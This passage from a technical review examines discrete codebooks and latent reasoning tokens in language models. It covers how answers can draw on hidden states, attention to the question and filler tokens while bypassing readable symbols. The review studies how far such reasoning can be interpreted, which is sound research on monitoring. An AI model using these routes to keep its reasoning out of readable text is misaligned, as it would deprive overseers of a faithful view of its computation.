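| Songs | 20.0% | 32.5% | 85.0% |

On the children's stories, the milder test was enough to raise mentions of fire from 2.5% to 100%, flowers from 0% to 90% and dragons from 2.5% to 65%. Although the model received the code at every token, the topic often appeared many words into the text, where it fitted the context. In one example, an account of a war turned into a description of a video game about battles. In the published version of the paper, Tamkin and colleagues also report steering the gender of pronouns.

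The codes clearly influence what the model writes about. For video games, the stronger test changed the codes in only four of the 384 heads. But the numbers in the last column probably overstate how much influence a topic code normally has. The model always selects eight different codes, so it never produces eight copies of one code on its own, and the milder test had a much smaller effect on films and songs. The measure was also crude, since a text counted as being about football if it contained any of a few words such as "player" or "league". Because a topic is a broad property of a text, showing that a code makes football more likely is less informative than the finite state machine test, where the code's meaning predicted a specific distribution over the next digit.

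*Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) criticises Codebook Features for changing the transformer's architecture, slowing it down and relying mainly on qualitative evidence of interpretability. The first two criticisms match Tamkin and colleagues' own measurements. The third is fair for the language models but less fair for the finite state machine, where Tamkin and colleagues measured the precision of the codes and the effect of replacing them.

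### Codebooks fitted to an unchanged network

Training a model with codebooks also changes the model, and Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that they are interpreting a new network rather than the original one. Someone who wants to understand an existing model can instead leave its weights unchanged, collect its hidden states and fit a codebook to them.

In *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026) present a method called VQLC, which trains a small encoder, a codebook of 400 codes and a decoder to reconstruct hidden states from a model's last layer. Each code stands for a "concept", which consists of the average of the encoded vectors assigned to that code and a list of the words those vectors came from. On news articles, one code grouped the names of baseball players, such as "Jeter" and "Ramirez", and another grouped terms to do with clinical drugs and cancer treatment.

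They tested the method on four language models and three tasks: classifying news articles by subject, judging whether film reviews were positive, and detecting toxic comments. For each input, they found the concept assigned to the hidden state from which the model makes its decision. They then removed the concept's direction v from that state h by orthogonal projection:

h′ = h − ((h · v) / (v · v)) v

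If the model relies on that direction, its confidence in its answer should change. Yu and colleagues compared VQLC with k-means and with hierarchical clustering, which builds groups by repeatedly merging the most similar ones. For toxic comments, the average changes in three of the models were:

| Model | VQLC | K-means | Hierarchical clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.466 | 0.483 | 0.481 |
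| Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | 0.123 | 0.050 | 0.080 |
| Qwen2.5 (3 billion parameters) | 0.168 | 0.157 | 0.167 |

VQLC had the largest effect in seven of the 12 combinations of model and task, sometimes by a tiny margin, and its lead was clearest on Llama. Its advantage in memory use was clearer. With 500,000 hidden states, it needed about 2.5 gigabytes and k-means needed 17.5, while hierarchical clustering used 229 gigabytes for 200,000 states and failed beyond that. Three language models acting as judges compared the concepts as explanations of the classifier's answers, and VQLC had the best average rank in eight of the 12 settings. These rankings were based on the text and the classifier's answer, so they reflect whether a concept made a plausible explanation, not whether the classifier had used it.

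The projection test is also less specific than replacing a code. Projecting out v has the same effect as projecting out −v, so if the codes for praise and criticism lie in opposite directions, removing either gives the same altered state. A large change in the output then does not show which of the two concepts the model was using. The test is evidence that a direction matters, which is weaker than evidence that the model distinguishes the 400 codes.

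*Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to two layers of a frozen model. Its cross-layer VQ-VAE (CLVQ-VAE) quantises the hidden states at a lower layer and trains a decoder to predict those at a higher one, such as layer 12 from layer 8. The method aims to find concepts that persist across layers, since the residual stream carries much of the same information from each layer to the next. During training, it samples each vector's code from the five nearest, with closer codes more likely, which spreads the vectors over more of the codebook.

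The decoder also receives the lower-layer states before quantisation, so the codebook is not a true bottleneck. Garg and colleagues, who also tried a decoder without this direct input, argue that the input can carry low-level details and leave the codes free to represent broader concepts. But the input could also carry the broader concepts, so the decoder could predict the higher layer accurately even if the codes did not contain what the model computed between the two layers.

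Garg and colleagues also tested their concepts by projection. For each sentence, they found the word that most influenced the model's prediction, removed the direction of that word's code from the vector representing the sentence, and measured a probe's accuracy on the altered vector. CLVQ-VAE reduced accuracy the most in five of 12 settings. None of the alternatives, which were clustering, a single-layer codebook and two kinds of sparse autoencoder, did so in more than three. The size of the effect varied widely. On film reviews, the probe's accuracy fell by 93.2% with RoBERTa, to 5.9%, but by only 13.3% with Llama 2. On news articles with Llama 2, it fell by 1.6%.

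The probe's 5.9% accuracy on RoBERTa is oddly low. The reviews have only two labels, so a probe with no information about them should be right about half the time if the labels are equally common. This probe was wrong almost every time, so the altered vector still contained the review's sentiment, but in a reversed form. The removed direction mattered to the probe, but removing it did not erase the concept. The single-layer codebook produced nearly the same result, at 6.3%.

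A study with people gives better evidence that the codes are readable. Garg and colleagues showed 14 participants word clouds for the codes from 19 film reviews, but not the reviews, and asked them to guess whether the model had judged each review positive or negative. Participants matched the model's answer 78.2% of the time with CLVQ-VAE and 54.1% with clustering, and they also agreed with each other more often with CLVQ-VAE. The sample of reviews was small, and participants could choose between two labels without understanding a code in much detail.

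Codes fitted after training describe the network's states without constraining them. The network still uses the original hidden state h, while a reader sees the code, which gives a reconstruction ĥ. The reconstruction error, h − ĥ, may contain information the network needs.

Suppose a hidden state has two numbers. The first is 10 or −10, depending on the topic of the text, and the second is 0.3 or −0.3, depending on whether the answer to a question is yes or no. If the four combinations are equally common and the codebook has two codes, the best codes are (10, 0) and (−10, 0). They account for 99.9% of the variation in the hidden states but are the same whether the answer is yes or no. The network can still answer every question correctly by using the second number, which is entirely in the reconstruction error. If it had to answer using only the codes, it would be right half the time, and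 training to reduce the language-modelling loss would then push it to represent the answer in a code.

Tamkin and colleagues observed this gap when testing which parts of their training procedure were necessary. They fitted codebooks to the attention heads of a frozen model using only the reconstruction loss, then made the model run on the codes. On the Wikipedia text, the model predicted 28.4% of tokens correctly, compared with 46.2% when its weights could adapt to the codebooks. On the finite state machine, 43.4% of transitions were valid, compared with 96.4%. The researchers did not tune each version thoroughly, so better settings might narrow these differences. Still, the codes left out much of what these networks needed, even though they summarised the activations reasonably well.

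### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders are the more common way of breaking up the hidden states of an unchanged network. A sparse autoencoder represents a state approximately as a weighted sum, h ≈ Σ fᵢdᵢ, where the dᵢ are learned directions and training pushes most of the weights fᵢ towards zero. It differs from a codebook mainly in that each active feature has a strength as well as an identity. This suits graded properties such as sentiment, for which a codebook needs several codes or combinations of codes. But as Tamkin and colleagues point out, it isn't obvious whether a strength of 0.52 means a feature is present, and small weights can carry information that a reader overlooks. A code is either active or not, which removes this ambiguity, though a single code can still stand for several things. Sparse autoencoders, like VQLC, do not constrain the network, so their reconstructions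 can also leave out information that it uses.

Yu and colleagues compared VQLC with ready-made sparse autoencoders, and on toxic comments the result depended on how they removed the autoencoder features. In one test on a Qwen model, they treated each state's most active feature as its only concept and removed the corresponding direction. This changed the model's confidence by 0.093, versus 0.304 for VQLC. When they instead set the five most active features to zero and decoded the result, the change was 0.327, slightly more than for VQLC. On film reviews, VQLC had a much larger effect than the autoencoders with both removal methods. The comparison is also uneven because they fitted VQLC to the training data for each task. They treat VQLC and sparse autoencoders as complementary.

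Sparse autoencoders are easier to scale than codebooks, partly because they don't require retraining the model. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) applied them to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model made by Anthropic.

### Later designs

There appears to be no published replication of Codebook Features in a model with more than 410 million parameters. Some newer language models have codebooks in their layers, but for other purposes.

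*Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (2026) uses a codebook to improve performance. The model averages the hidden states of several neighbouring tokens into one vector, which the paper calls a concept. A form of product quantisation turns the vector into a set of codes, and the model learns to predict the next concept's codes from the continuous versions of the earlier concepts. The codes are therefore training targets and do not limit the information the model can retain.

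A follow-up, *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026), describes a model that passes on a weighted mixture of codes instead of choosing one. The weights can carry information that the top code alone does not show, as with the blended outputs of Gumbel-softmax. The part of the model that produces the text also receives the original token-level hidden states, which a list of the highest-weighted codes would leave out.

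*Dynamic Latent Routing* (2026) uses codes to steer the model. At one chosen layer, the model selects a code for each chunk of text and adds a multiple of the code's vector to every hidden state in the chunk:

h ← h + αe

Here e is the code's vector and α is a fixed number that sets the steering strength. The original hidden state remains part of the sum, so the code changes what the layer passes on without limiting it. Replacing a code could show whether it affects the text, but even fully understanding the codes would leave the rest of the hidden state unexplained.

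## Latent tokens written in place of verbal reasoning

Other researchers train a language model to write new tokens where it would otherwise reason in words. The main difficulty is that the model has not yet learned what to do with these tokens. It has been trained on trillions of ordinary tokens but none of the new ones, and a new token's embedding, the vector that the model looks up when it reads the token, usually starts as random numbers.

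Token Assorted turns pieces of an existing verbal rationale into codes. Abstract Chain-of-Thought starts with meaningless tokens and trains the model to use them. DLR turns whole rationales into codes, then uses rewards to change how the model writes those codes.

### Compressing the start of a rationale

In *Token Assorted*, Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025) replace the opening of a rationale with codes and leave the rest in words. They argue that a model could do without much of the text in a rationale, because that text only keeps the language coherent.

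A VQ-VAE first learns to turn each chunk of 16 text tokens into a single code, and its decoder learns to rebuild the chunk from that code. The codebook has 1,024 codes for mathematics, 512 for a maze task and 64 for logic puzzles.

A choice among 1,024 codes carries at most 10 bits, far too few to specify 16 arbitrary tokens. But the decoder also receives a vector that summarises the question, so the same code can decode to different text for different questions. A code could stand for something like "multiply the two quantities", with the question supplying the numbers.

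The language model then trains on sequences that mix codes and words. For a question P, a rationale with tokens c₁ to c_t and a solution S, the sequence is

P, z₁, …, z_{m/16}, c_{m+1}, …, c_t, S

where the first m tokens of the rationale have become m/16 codes. If the rationale has 48 tokens and m is 32, the model learns to write two codes and then the last 16 tokens in English. Special markers show where the codes begin and end.

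Su and colleagues choose m at random from 0 to 256 for each training example, so the model sometimes sees a fully verbal rationale and sometimes one that opens with up to 16 codes. Earlier methods removed the text gradually over several stages of training, but this one needs only one stage and uses the ordinary next-token loss.

They fine-tuned three Llama models on 395,000 mathematics problems, with rationales written by the much larger Llama 3.1 405B. These are the averages over seven mathematics benchmarks:

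| Model | Accuracy, answer only | Accuracy, verbal rationale | Accuracy, codes then words | Tokens, verbal | Tokens, codes then words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 4.6% | 14.1% | 17.8% | 655 | 518 |
| 3 billion | 6.7% | 25.2% | 28.1% | 643 | 514 |
| 8 billion | 9.6% | 33.4% | 37.9% | 579 | 514 |

The mixed version was more accurate at all three sizes, and its responses were about 17% shorter on average. The largest gain that Su and colleagues highlight, 13.3 percentage points on a benchmark from China's college entrance exam, is based on only 30 questions, of which the 8-billion-parameter model got nine right instead of five. On GSM8K, a much larger set of grade-school word problems, the same model's accuracy rose from 80.1% to 84.1%.

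The savings were greater on artificial tasks. On ProsQA, a set of logic problems, accuracy rose from 77.5% to 96.2% while the average response fell from 49 tokens to 11. On mazes where the model has to collect keys to open doors, it found a valid route in at least one of ten attempts on 62.8% of problems, up from 43%.

The mathematical results depend heavily on the words left in the rationale. When Su and colleagues replaced the entire rationale with codes, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 15.0%, compared with 9.6% for answering directly and 33.4% for verbal reasoning. Replacing the rationale gradually during training gave 15.8%. Replacing each chunk of the rationale with a probability of one half gave 36.3%.

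Su and colleagues suggest that the remaining text helps the model connect the new tokens with the language it has already learned. Another explanation is that the model does most of its calculating in that text. In one of their examples, Mark has $50, earns $10 a day and wants a bike that costs $300. The model writes a code, which seems to replace little more than an introductory phrase, and then works out in English that he needs another $250 and that this will take 25 days.

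Su and colleagues call their latent representation semantically meaningful. They acknowledge that opaque tokens may raise safety concerns, but say the VQ-VAE decoder mitigates these by turning the codes back into readable text. To explain the gains in accuracy, they examined attention weights on two questions and found that the mixed model attended more to numbers and words for mathematical operations than the verbal model did. This is evidence about how the model reads a question, not about what its codes mean.

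*iCLP* (Chen and Niu, 2025) uses codes for planning and keeps all of the reasoning in words. DeepSeek-V3 splits each worked solution into steps and writes a short plan for each step. An autoencoder compresses each plan into six codes from a codebook of 2,048, or at most 66 bits, and a decoder learns to rebuild the plan from the codes. A language model then trains on sequences that alternate between a coded plan and the step it describes.

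Chen and Niu report that this improved accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks by more than 10% on average over the original models, and used 10% fewer tokens than prompting for verbal reasoning. They also say it preserves the interpretability of chain of thought. The English steps remain readable, but they don't show what the codes contributed. *The Latent Space* (2026), a survey of latent reasoning, lists a related system, GainRouter, whose codebook represents strategies.

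### Tokens that start with no meaning

In Abstract Chain-of-Thought, Ramji and colleagues add 64 tokens with arbitrary names to the model's vocabulary instead of compressing text into codes. The model writes up to 128 of these tokens between two markers and then responds in ordinary language. Between the markers, the decoding procedure sets the probability of every ordinary token to zero, so the model can't reason in English there. Each abstract token carries at most 6 bits.

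Ideally, training would maximise the probability of the correct answer y to a question x, taking every possible abstract string z into account:

log p(y | x) = log Σ_z p(z | x) p(y | x, z)

With 64 tokens and up to 128 positions, there are more than 10²³¹ possible strings, so computing this sum is infeasible. Ramji and colleagues instead train on one string at a time, first in a warm-up and then with reinforcement learning.

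The warm-up uses 600,000 examples, each with a question, a verbal rationale and an answer, and it has three rounds. Each round begins with supervised training on sequences that contain the question, the rationale, an abstract string and the answer, in that order. A mask controls which earlier parts of the sequence each part can attend to:

| Part of the sequence | Question | Verbal rationale | Abstract string |
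|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract string | Visible | Visible | Earlier tokens visible |
| Answer | Visible | Hidden | Visible |

The mask prevents the answer from copying from the rationale, so useful information in the rationale can reach the answer only through the positions of the abstract tokens. Training therefore favors storing information at those positions.

In the first round, Ramji and colleagues generate the abstract strings at random. For each step of the rationale, they draw a random number of tokens, up to half the step's length, and pick each token with equal probability. In later rounds, the model reads the question and the rationale and writes the abstract string itself. The loss covers both the abstract tokens and the answer, so the model learns to predict the string as well as the answer.

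They describe the bottleneck with an inequality:

I(C; Y | X, Z) ≤ I(C; H_Z | X, Z)

Here X is the question, C the verbal rationale, Z the abstract string, Y the answer, and H_Z the hidden states at the string's positions. Given the question and the string, the answer can contain no more information about the rationale than those hidden states do. The inequality limits the information that passes through the continuous hidden states, not the information the tokens' 6-bit identities can carry. In the first round, the identities are random and contain no information about the rationale, so any such information in the answer must come from the hidden states.

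The rationale won't be available when people use the model, so each round ends with training that leaves it out. The model generates an abstract string from the question alone, then trains on the question, this string and the correct answer. Ramji and colleagues call this self-distillation because the model learns from its own strings.

After the warm-up comes reinforcement learning with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The model makes several attempts at the same question, each with its own abstract string and response. A separate language model, gpt-oss-20b, gives each attempt a score R from 0 to 10, and GRPO compares this with the scores of the other attempts:

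A = (R − mean of the scores) / (standard deviation of the scores)

Suppose four attempts score 9, 7, 4 and 4. The mean is 6 and the standard deviation is about 2.1, so the advantages A are about 1.4, 0.5, −0.9 and −0.9. Training makes both the abstract tokens and the words of the response more likely for the first two attempts and less likely for the other two. The scoring criteria include accuracy, helpfulness and clarity, but none measures whether an abstract token keeps the same meaning from one problem to the next.

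Ramji and colleagues tested the method with Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on the 500 competition problems in MATH-500. The token counts include both the reasoning and the response.

| Training | Accuracy | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 82.4% | 1,205 |
| Pause tokens | 78.6% | 142 |
| Answers only | 85.8% | 394 |
| Stepwise internalisation | 88.6% | 169 |
| Verbal reasoning, supervised | 89.8% | 1,522 |
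| Verbal reasoning, supervised and reinforcement learning | 92.6% | 1,671 |
| Abstract tokens, reinforcement learning only | 82.0% | 118 |
| Abstract tokens, warm-up only | 88.0% | 173 |
| Abstract tokens, warm-up and reinforcement learning | 90.8% | 144 |

The final model came within two percentage points of the best verbal model while generating less than a tenth as many tokens. It needed both the warm-up and the reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning alone left it slightly worse than the original model, presumably because the tokens had no meaning for the training to build on.

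Pause tokens are copies of a single filler token, which give the model more positions to compute in but no choice of symbol. The model using them scored 12 points lower than the one using abstract tokens, so extra positions alone did not account for the result. However, the pause-token model apparently went through only fine-tuning, without the warm-up or the reinforcement learning, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to the larger vocabulary.

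Stepwise internalisation is a tougher comparison. It removes the steps of a verbal rationale one by one during training, until the model answers without any. It reached 88.6%, slightly more than the abstract tokens did before reinforcement learning, though the abstract tokens did better on the two other benchmarks with the same model. Reinforcement learning raised the abstract model's score by 2.8 points to 90.8%, and raised the verbal model's by the same amount. Ramji and colleagues don't report results for reinforcement learning after stepwise internalisation, so we can't tell whether a model with neither abstract tokens nor a verbal rationale could also have reached 90.8%.

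Abstract tokens also performed comparably to verbal reasoning on other tests and with a larger model. On HotpotQA, where questions require combining several facts, the abstract model scored 58.8 and the best verbal model 58.1. On AlpacaEval, which tests following general instructions, they scored 60.8 and 58.4. With Qwen3-32B, the larger model, abstract tokens reached 94.6% on MATH-500, compared with 95.0% for verbal reasoning.

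Ramji and colleagues call the 64 tokens a learned "reasoning language", partly because the model's frequency of use for each token follows a pattern similar to that of words in human languages. They don't claim that people can read it, and they recommend the method for settings where the reasoning doesn't need to be readable. They consider it an advantage that the tokens don't have to reconstruct a teacher's rationale, because the model can then find other ways of reasoning.

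### Codes made from pictures of text

*Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* describes DLR, which first renders the text of a rationale as an image. An encoder from DeepSeek-OCR2, a system for reading text in images, turns the image into a short sequence of vectors. DLR then replaces each vector with one of 10,000 codes, so each code carries at most 13.3 bits.

Rendering text as an image compresses the text considerably. A square image with sides of L pixels produces (L/64)² vectors, so one with sides of 1,024 pixels produces 256. An image of that size can hold a rationale of up to 2,048 text tokens, eight times the number of vectors. A rationale that fits in 128 by 128 pixels needs only four codes.

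The number of codes depends on how much space the text takes up, not on how many reasoning steps it contains. Chang and colleagues describe each code as an interpretable unit of meaning, but their procedure does not align the codes with individual steps.

A decoder, also taken from DeepSeek-OCR2, learns to reproduce about a million rationales from their codes, and the encoder and codebook train along with it. Early in training, the decoder also trains on the continuous vectors, but the weight of this loss term falls to zero during the first pass through the data. Unlike the decoder in Token Assorted, this one doesn't receive the question, so it has to get the details of a problem from the codes or guess them.

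The language model then goes through three stages of training. The main version uses GSM8K-Aug, an enlarged set of 385,000 grade-school problems.

The first stage, latent-text alignment, connects the codes to language. The model stays frozen, and training changes only two small layers, which convert between the codebook's vectors and the model's. Each training sequence contains the codes for a rationale followed by the rationale's text. To reduce the loss, the layers must convert the codes into vectors from which the frozen model can predict that text.

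The next stage is supervised fine-tuning on 300,000 of the problems. The model reads a question and learns to write the codes of the teacher's rationale and then the answer, with no verbal reasoning. This stage updates the whole model and the codebook's vectors.

In the last stage, the model writes its own codes and answers for the remaining 85,000 problems. It makes 32 attempts at each, and GRPO rewards correct answers. Smaller rewards go to attempts that use the right format and to those whose decoded text leads another model to the correct answer.

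The text decoder keeps training during the supervised stage because the vectors of the codes are changing. Chang and colleagues place a stop-gradient between the decoder and the language model, so the decoder learns to translate the codes without affecting how the language model represents them. Without the stop-gradient, training might make the codes easier to translate but the language model less accurate.

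The decoder therefore has no part in computing the answer, though a good translation is evidence that the codes contain information about the rationale. This helps explain how Wei and colleagues could recover reasoning from DLR's codes and still find that replacing the codes had almost no effect on accuracy.

With Qwen3-VL-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters that accepts both text and images, the results were:

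| Training | GSM8K-Aug | GSM-Hard | SVAMP | MultiArith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 26.2% | 9.5% | 70.0% | 85.6% |
| DLR, supervised | 48.0% | 14.7% | 68.7% | 97.8% |
| DLR, with reinforcement learning | 63.3% | 18.3% | 72.7% | 98.3% |
| Verbal reasoning, supervised | 81.2% | 53.4% | 84.3% | 98.3% |

On GSM8K-Aug, DLR wrote an average of 6.5 codes per problem, while verbal reasoning used 127 tokens. DLR also scored much higher than rival methods that use continuous vectors. Of the rivals for which Chang and colleagues report a GSM8K-Aug score with this model, the strongest was Render-of-Thought, which reached 37.8% with 32 vectors.

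DLR falls well short of verbal reasoning on most of these tests, and the table probably understates the gap. The verbal model had only supervised training, and the supervised version of DLR was 33 points behind it on GSM8K-Aug. The gap is widest on GSM-Hard, which uses GSM8K problems with much larger numbers. Seven codes can carry up to 93 bits, and a seven-digit number needs about 23, so capacity alone doesn't explain this. DLR learned its codebook from ordinary rationales, in which such large numbers are probably rare, so it may not be able to encode them well.

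Chang and colleagues also removed parts of the training to see how much each contributed. Without the alignment stage, accuracy on GSM8K-Aug fell from 63.3% to 49.6%. Removing only the reward for decoded text reduced it to 59.6%, so most of the improvement from reinforcement learning came from the other rewards. Without supervised fine-tuning, accuracy fell to 21.4%, lower than for direct answers, so reinforcement learning could not teach the model to use the codes from scratch. Ramji and colleagues found something similar with their abstract tokens.

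On MATH-500, an 8-billion-parameter version of DLR scored 39.8% after supervised training and 54.0% after reinforcement learning, using fewer than 30 codes per problem. Direct answers scored 33.5% and verbal reasoning 69.4%. With a 2-billion-parameter model, DLR outperformed supervised verbal reasoning, 34.0% to 29.2%, perhaps because such a small model benefits less from long rationales.

Token Assorted and Abstract Chain-of-Thought both came out before DLR, which Chang and colleagues call the first discrete latent reasoning framework. Token Assorted appeared more than a year earlier, although it leaves most of the reasoning in words.

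### How much of the reasoning stays in words

Raw scores are a poor basis for ranking these systems. On MATH-500, Abstract Chain-of-Thought reached 90.8% and DLR reached 54.0% with models of similar size, but Qwen3-8B already scored 82.4% before Ramji and colleagues trained it. Their training set was also about 50 times larger than the one Chang and colleagues used for this benchmark.

A comparison of each system with its own verbal baseline is more informative:

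| System and test | Learned symbols | Verbal reasoning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token Assorted, average of seven benchmarks (8 billion parameters) | 37.9% | 33.4% | +4.5 |
| Abstract Chain-of-Thought, MATH-500 (8 billion) | 90.8% | 92.6% | −1.8 |
| DLR, GSM8K-Aug (4 billion) | 63.3% | 81.2% | −17.9 |

The differences correspond to how much ordinary text each system keeps. Token Assorted still writes hundreds of words of reasoning, while DLR allows only codes before the answer. Abstract Chain-of-Thought has no verbal rationale, but it doesn't restrict the response to codes, so the model can explain its solution and do some of its reasoning there in words.

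The final abstract model's continued use of ordinary text is clearest on AIME'25, a set of difficult competition problems, where the model scored 24.4% and wrote 3,438 tokens per problem. If the limit of 128 abstract tokens applied here too, more than 3,300 of these were ordinary text written after the abstract string, so the model had not replaced long verbal reasoning with a short string of symbols on these problems.

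The reduction of up to 11.6 times in reasoning tokens claimed for Abstract Chain-of-Thought matches the ratio of total lengths on MATH-500 (1,671 to 144), which include the response. The ratio is a fair measure of how much less the model costs to run, but not of how many words of reasoning each abstract token replaces.

The systems differ in so many other ways that the pattern across them is only suggestive. Su and colleagues' experiment replacing the whole rationale is better evidence because it kept the models and benchmarks the same. Removing the remaining words cut average accuracy by more than half. Anyone who wants to follow the reasoning in these systems should read the ordinary text as well as the symbols.

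### Where the symbols get their content

In Token Assorted, the codes represent parts of a teacher's rationale. The VQ-VAE first fixes which pieces of text each code represents, and the language model then learns to predict the codes from the question. A reader can therefore start by translating the codes back into text. But the codes represent the beginning of the teacher's solution, and a model could learn to predict them without needing them to find the answer.

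The tokens in Abstract Chain-of-Thought get their content from both the rationale and the reward, but less directly. During the warm-up, the model learns to store information from the rationale in the hidden states at the tokens' positions, and reinforcement learning then favours strings that lead to good responses. No part of the training links a particular token to a particular piece of text. If we swapped the names of tokens C and AE, along with all the weights attached to them, the model would give the same responses and receive the same rewards. We could make the same swap in DLR, but we could make it in the decoder as well, and each code would keep its translation. Abstract Chain-of-Thought has no decoder, so people have to work out afterwards what its tokens mean, if they have stable meanings at all.

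DLR also combines the two sources, but in sequence. Its codes first acquire content from rationales, and rewards then change when the model writes them. During reinforcement learning, the codebook and the text decoder stay frozen while the language model changes, so the translation of a code can become outdated. Suppose that after supervised training, the model writes code 412 when a rationale doubles a number. Reinforcement learning might then train the model to write 412 at the start of other problems because this improves its answers, for reasons unrelated to doubling. The decoder would still translate the code as before. The reward for decoded text works against this drift, because a misleading translation is less likely to lead another model to the correct answer. However, that model also sees the question, so it may answer correctly even when the translation is wrong.

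## How information reaches the answer without passing through the symbol

Like the model that reads the translation of DLR's codes, the model that wrote them can see the question when it answers, and it has other sources of information too. These are the main routes to the answer, starting with the one that people have in mind when they read the symbols:

| Route | Path |
|---|---|
| The symbol itself | question → choice of symbol → answer |
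| Attention to the question | question → answer |
| Hidden states at the symbols' positions | question → states computed at those positions → answer |
| Parts of a layer without a codebook | earlier layer → residual stream → later layer |
| Leakage | question → extra detail in the choice of symbol → answer |

Information that leaks through a discrete symbol passes through the symbol's identity, so the leakage is not strictly a bypass. But a reader who knows only the symbol's label will miss it.

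### Attention to the question

Version B of the adding model computes its answer directly from the question, without using the symbol. Attention makes this possible in Token Assorted, Abstract Chain-of-Thought and DLR too.

Designers have a good reason to let a model use the question directly when it answers, because otherwise the symbols would have to carry every detail the answer needs. Five numbers below 1,000 in a word problem take about 50 bits, more than half of what DLR's codes for a typical problem can hold. But a model with direct access to the question can learn to answer from it and make little use of its symbols, as Wei and colleagues' tests suggest DLR did.

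### Hidden states at the symbols' positions

A symbol's identity determines only the vector that enters the first layer at its position. Attention then adds information from the question and earlier symbols, so the same symbol produces different hidden states in different problems. At each layer, the model stores vectors called keys and values for later positions to use. When the answer attends to a symbol, it uses these stored vectors, which depend on both the symbol and what the model has computed at that position.

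The stored vectors are far larger than the symbol. Qwen3-8B, the model that Ramji and colleagues trained, has 36 layers according to its published configuration. Each layer has eight key-value heads, and each head stores 128 numbers for the key and 128 for the value. That makes 2 × 36 × 8 × 128 = 73,728 numbers per position.

| What is stored or written | Maximum capacity in bits |
|---|---|
| One abstract token from a vocabulary of 64 | 6 |
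| 6.5 codes from a codebook of 10,000 (DLR's average) | 86 |
| 128 abstract tokens | 768 |
| Keys and values at one position in Qwen3-8B, at 16 bits per number | 1,179,648 |

For a full string of 128 abstract tokens, the stored vectors take up about 151 million bits. A network uses only a small part of this capacity, but even 0.001% of it would exceed 768 bits.

The information bound in Abstract Chain-of-Thought concerns this route. Given the question X, the information about the verbal rationale C that can reach the answer Y during the masked training has two parts:

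I(C; Y | X) ≤ I(C; Z | X) + I(C; H_Z | X, Z)

The first term is the information that the identities of the abstract tokens, Z, can carry, which is at most about 768 bits. The second term is the information that the hidden states at those tokens' positions, H_Z, add, and it is the right-hand side of Ramji and colleagues' inequality. Their bound therefore measures the information that bypasses the symbols rather than the information the symbols carry. Because the first round of training uses random tokens, the warm-up begins by teaching the model to use this bypass.

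After training, there is no rationale to attend to, and the hidden states depend only on the question and the tokens. Anyone with the question, the tokens and the network's weights could recompute them, so strictly they contain no additional information. But they do hold results the model has already computed. If the model has added two numbers from the question at the position of token AE, it can read the sum from that position when it writes the answer, even if it writes AE in many problems where the sum is different.

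Ramji and colleagues also tried vocabularies of 1 to 512 abstract tokens and report that the trends they observed persisted. Those trends were across training stages, so accuracy may have varied with vocabulary size. With a vocabulary of one, the string can differ between problems only in its length, so any benefit that doesn't come from length must come from the hidden states.

### Tokens with no content

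Researchers have studied this route most directly with filler tokens, which are the same for every problem. In *Think before you speak* (2023), Goyal and colleagues inserted copies of a single pause token at random places in a model's pretraining text. The training loss skipped every position where the next token was a pause, so the model could benefit from pauses only by using the extra positions to predict ordinary words. This improved results on a range of benchmarks, but adding pauses only during fine-tuning gave mixed results. Ramji and colleagues use this to explain why their pause-token model, which they only fine-tuned, did worse than the model they started from.

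*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed what the extra positions can compute by training a small transformer on 3SUM, a task in which the model has to say whether any three items in a list add up to zero modulo 10. For the items A = (0, 5), B = (7, 5), C = (2, 2) and D = (1, 3), the answer is yes, because B, C and D add up to (10, 10), which is (0, 0) modulo 10.

Checking every group of three in a single step is difficult for a transformer because attention compares positions in pairs. With a row of dots between the list and the answer, each dot can add up one pair, and the next layer can check whether a third item cancels the sum. A list of four items needs only six dots, one for each pair. The model reached 100% accuracy with the dots but failed without them, even after five times as many training steps.

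The model had difficulty learning to use the dots. It succeeded when the training data also included written solutions that listed the sum of every pair, since it can calculate these sums independently. It did not learn to use the dots from solutions in which each step depended on earlier ones, as steps in human reasoning usually do. Pfau and colleagues concluded that language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler, and earlier tests on Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 had found no improvement.

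That has changed with larger models. Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, tested DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, two large open-weight models with no special training in using filler. They put dots, or sequences such as "1 2 3 4 5", between the question and the answer, and did not let the models reason in words.

| Task | DeepSeek V3, without and with filler | Kimi K2, without and with filler |
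|---|---|---|
| Recall a fact and add a number | 54% → 72% | – |
| Recall two facts and add them | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Recall a name and give its last letter | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve a short system of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Filler helped another model of similar scale, Qwen 3 480B, only slightly on the letter task and not at all on addition. Filler placed before the question didn't help on these tasks, as expected if the computation at the dots needs information from the question.

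Brauer and colleagues then looked for the calculation inside the network. At one middle layer of DeepSeek V3, the answer position gave about 16% of its attention to the question when there was no filler. With filler, this fell to 3–4%, and 13–18% went to the dots, which were themselves attending to the question. Some of the traffic had moved from the direct route to this one:

question → hidden states at the dots → answer

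They used the logit lens to see what those states contained. It applies a model's final output step to a hidden state from an earlier layer to show which token that state favours. When a question asked for a sum, such as the atomic number of tungsten (74) plus that of carbon (6), the first number tended to appear at the early dots and the second at later ones. When the model answered correctly, the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When it answered wrongly, the two numbers were usually there but the sum was missing.

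They also tested whether the answer depended on these states. They took pairs of problems that added the same number to different facts, and copied the keys and values at 100 dots from the first problem into the second. The first problem's answer rose from 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking of likely tokens, and became the output in 13% of cases. In the same test on systems of equations, it rose from 236th to 15th. The copying changed the model's answer 35% of the time, but only 6% of the answers became those of the first problem.

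Both problems in a pair had identical dots, so none of this could come from the identity of the tokens. Complete swaps were fairly rare, probably because the original question was still visible. An automated procedure that combined the logit lens with a language model as judge recovered 82–94% of the intermediate values. So the hidden states can be readable when the tokens are not, at least on tasks with such clear intermediate steps.

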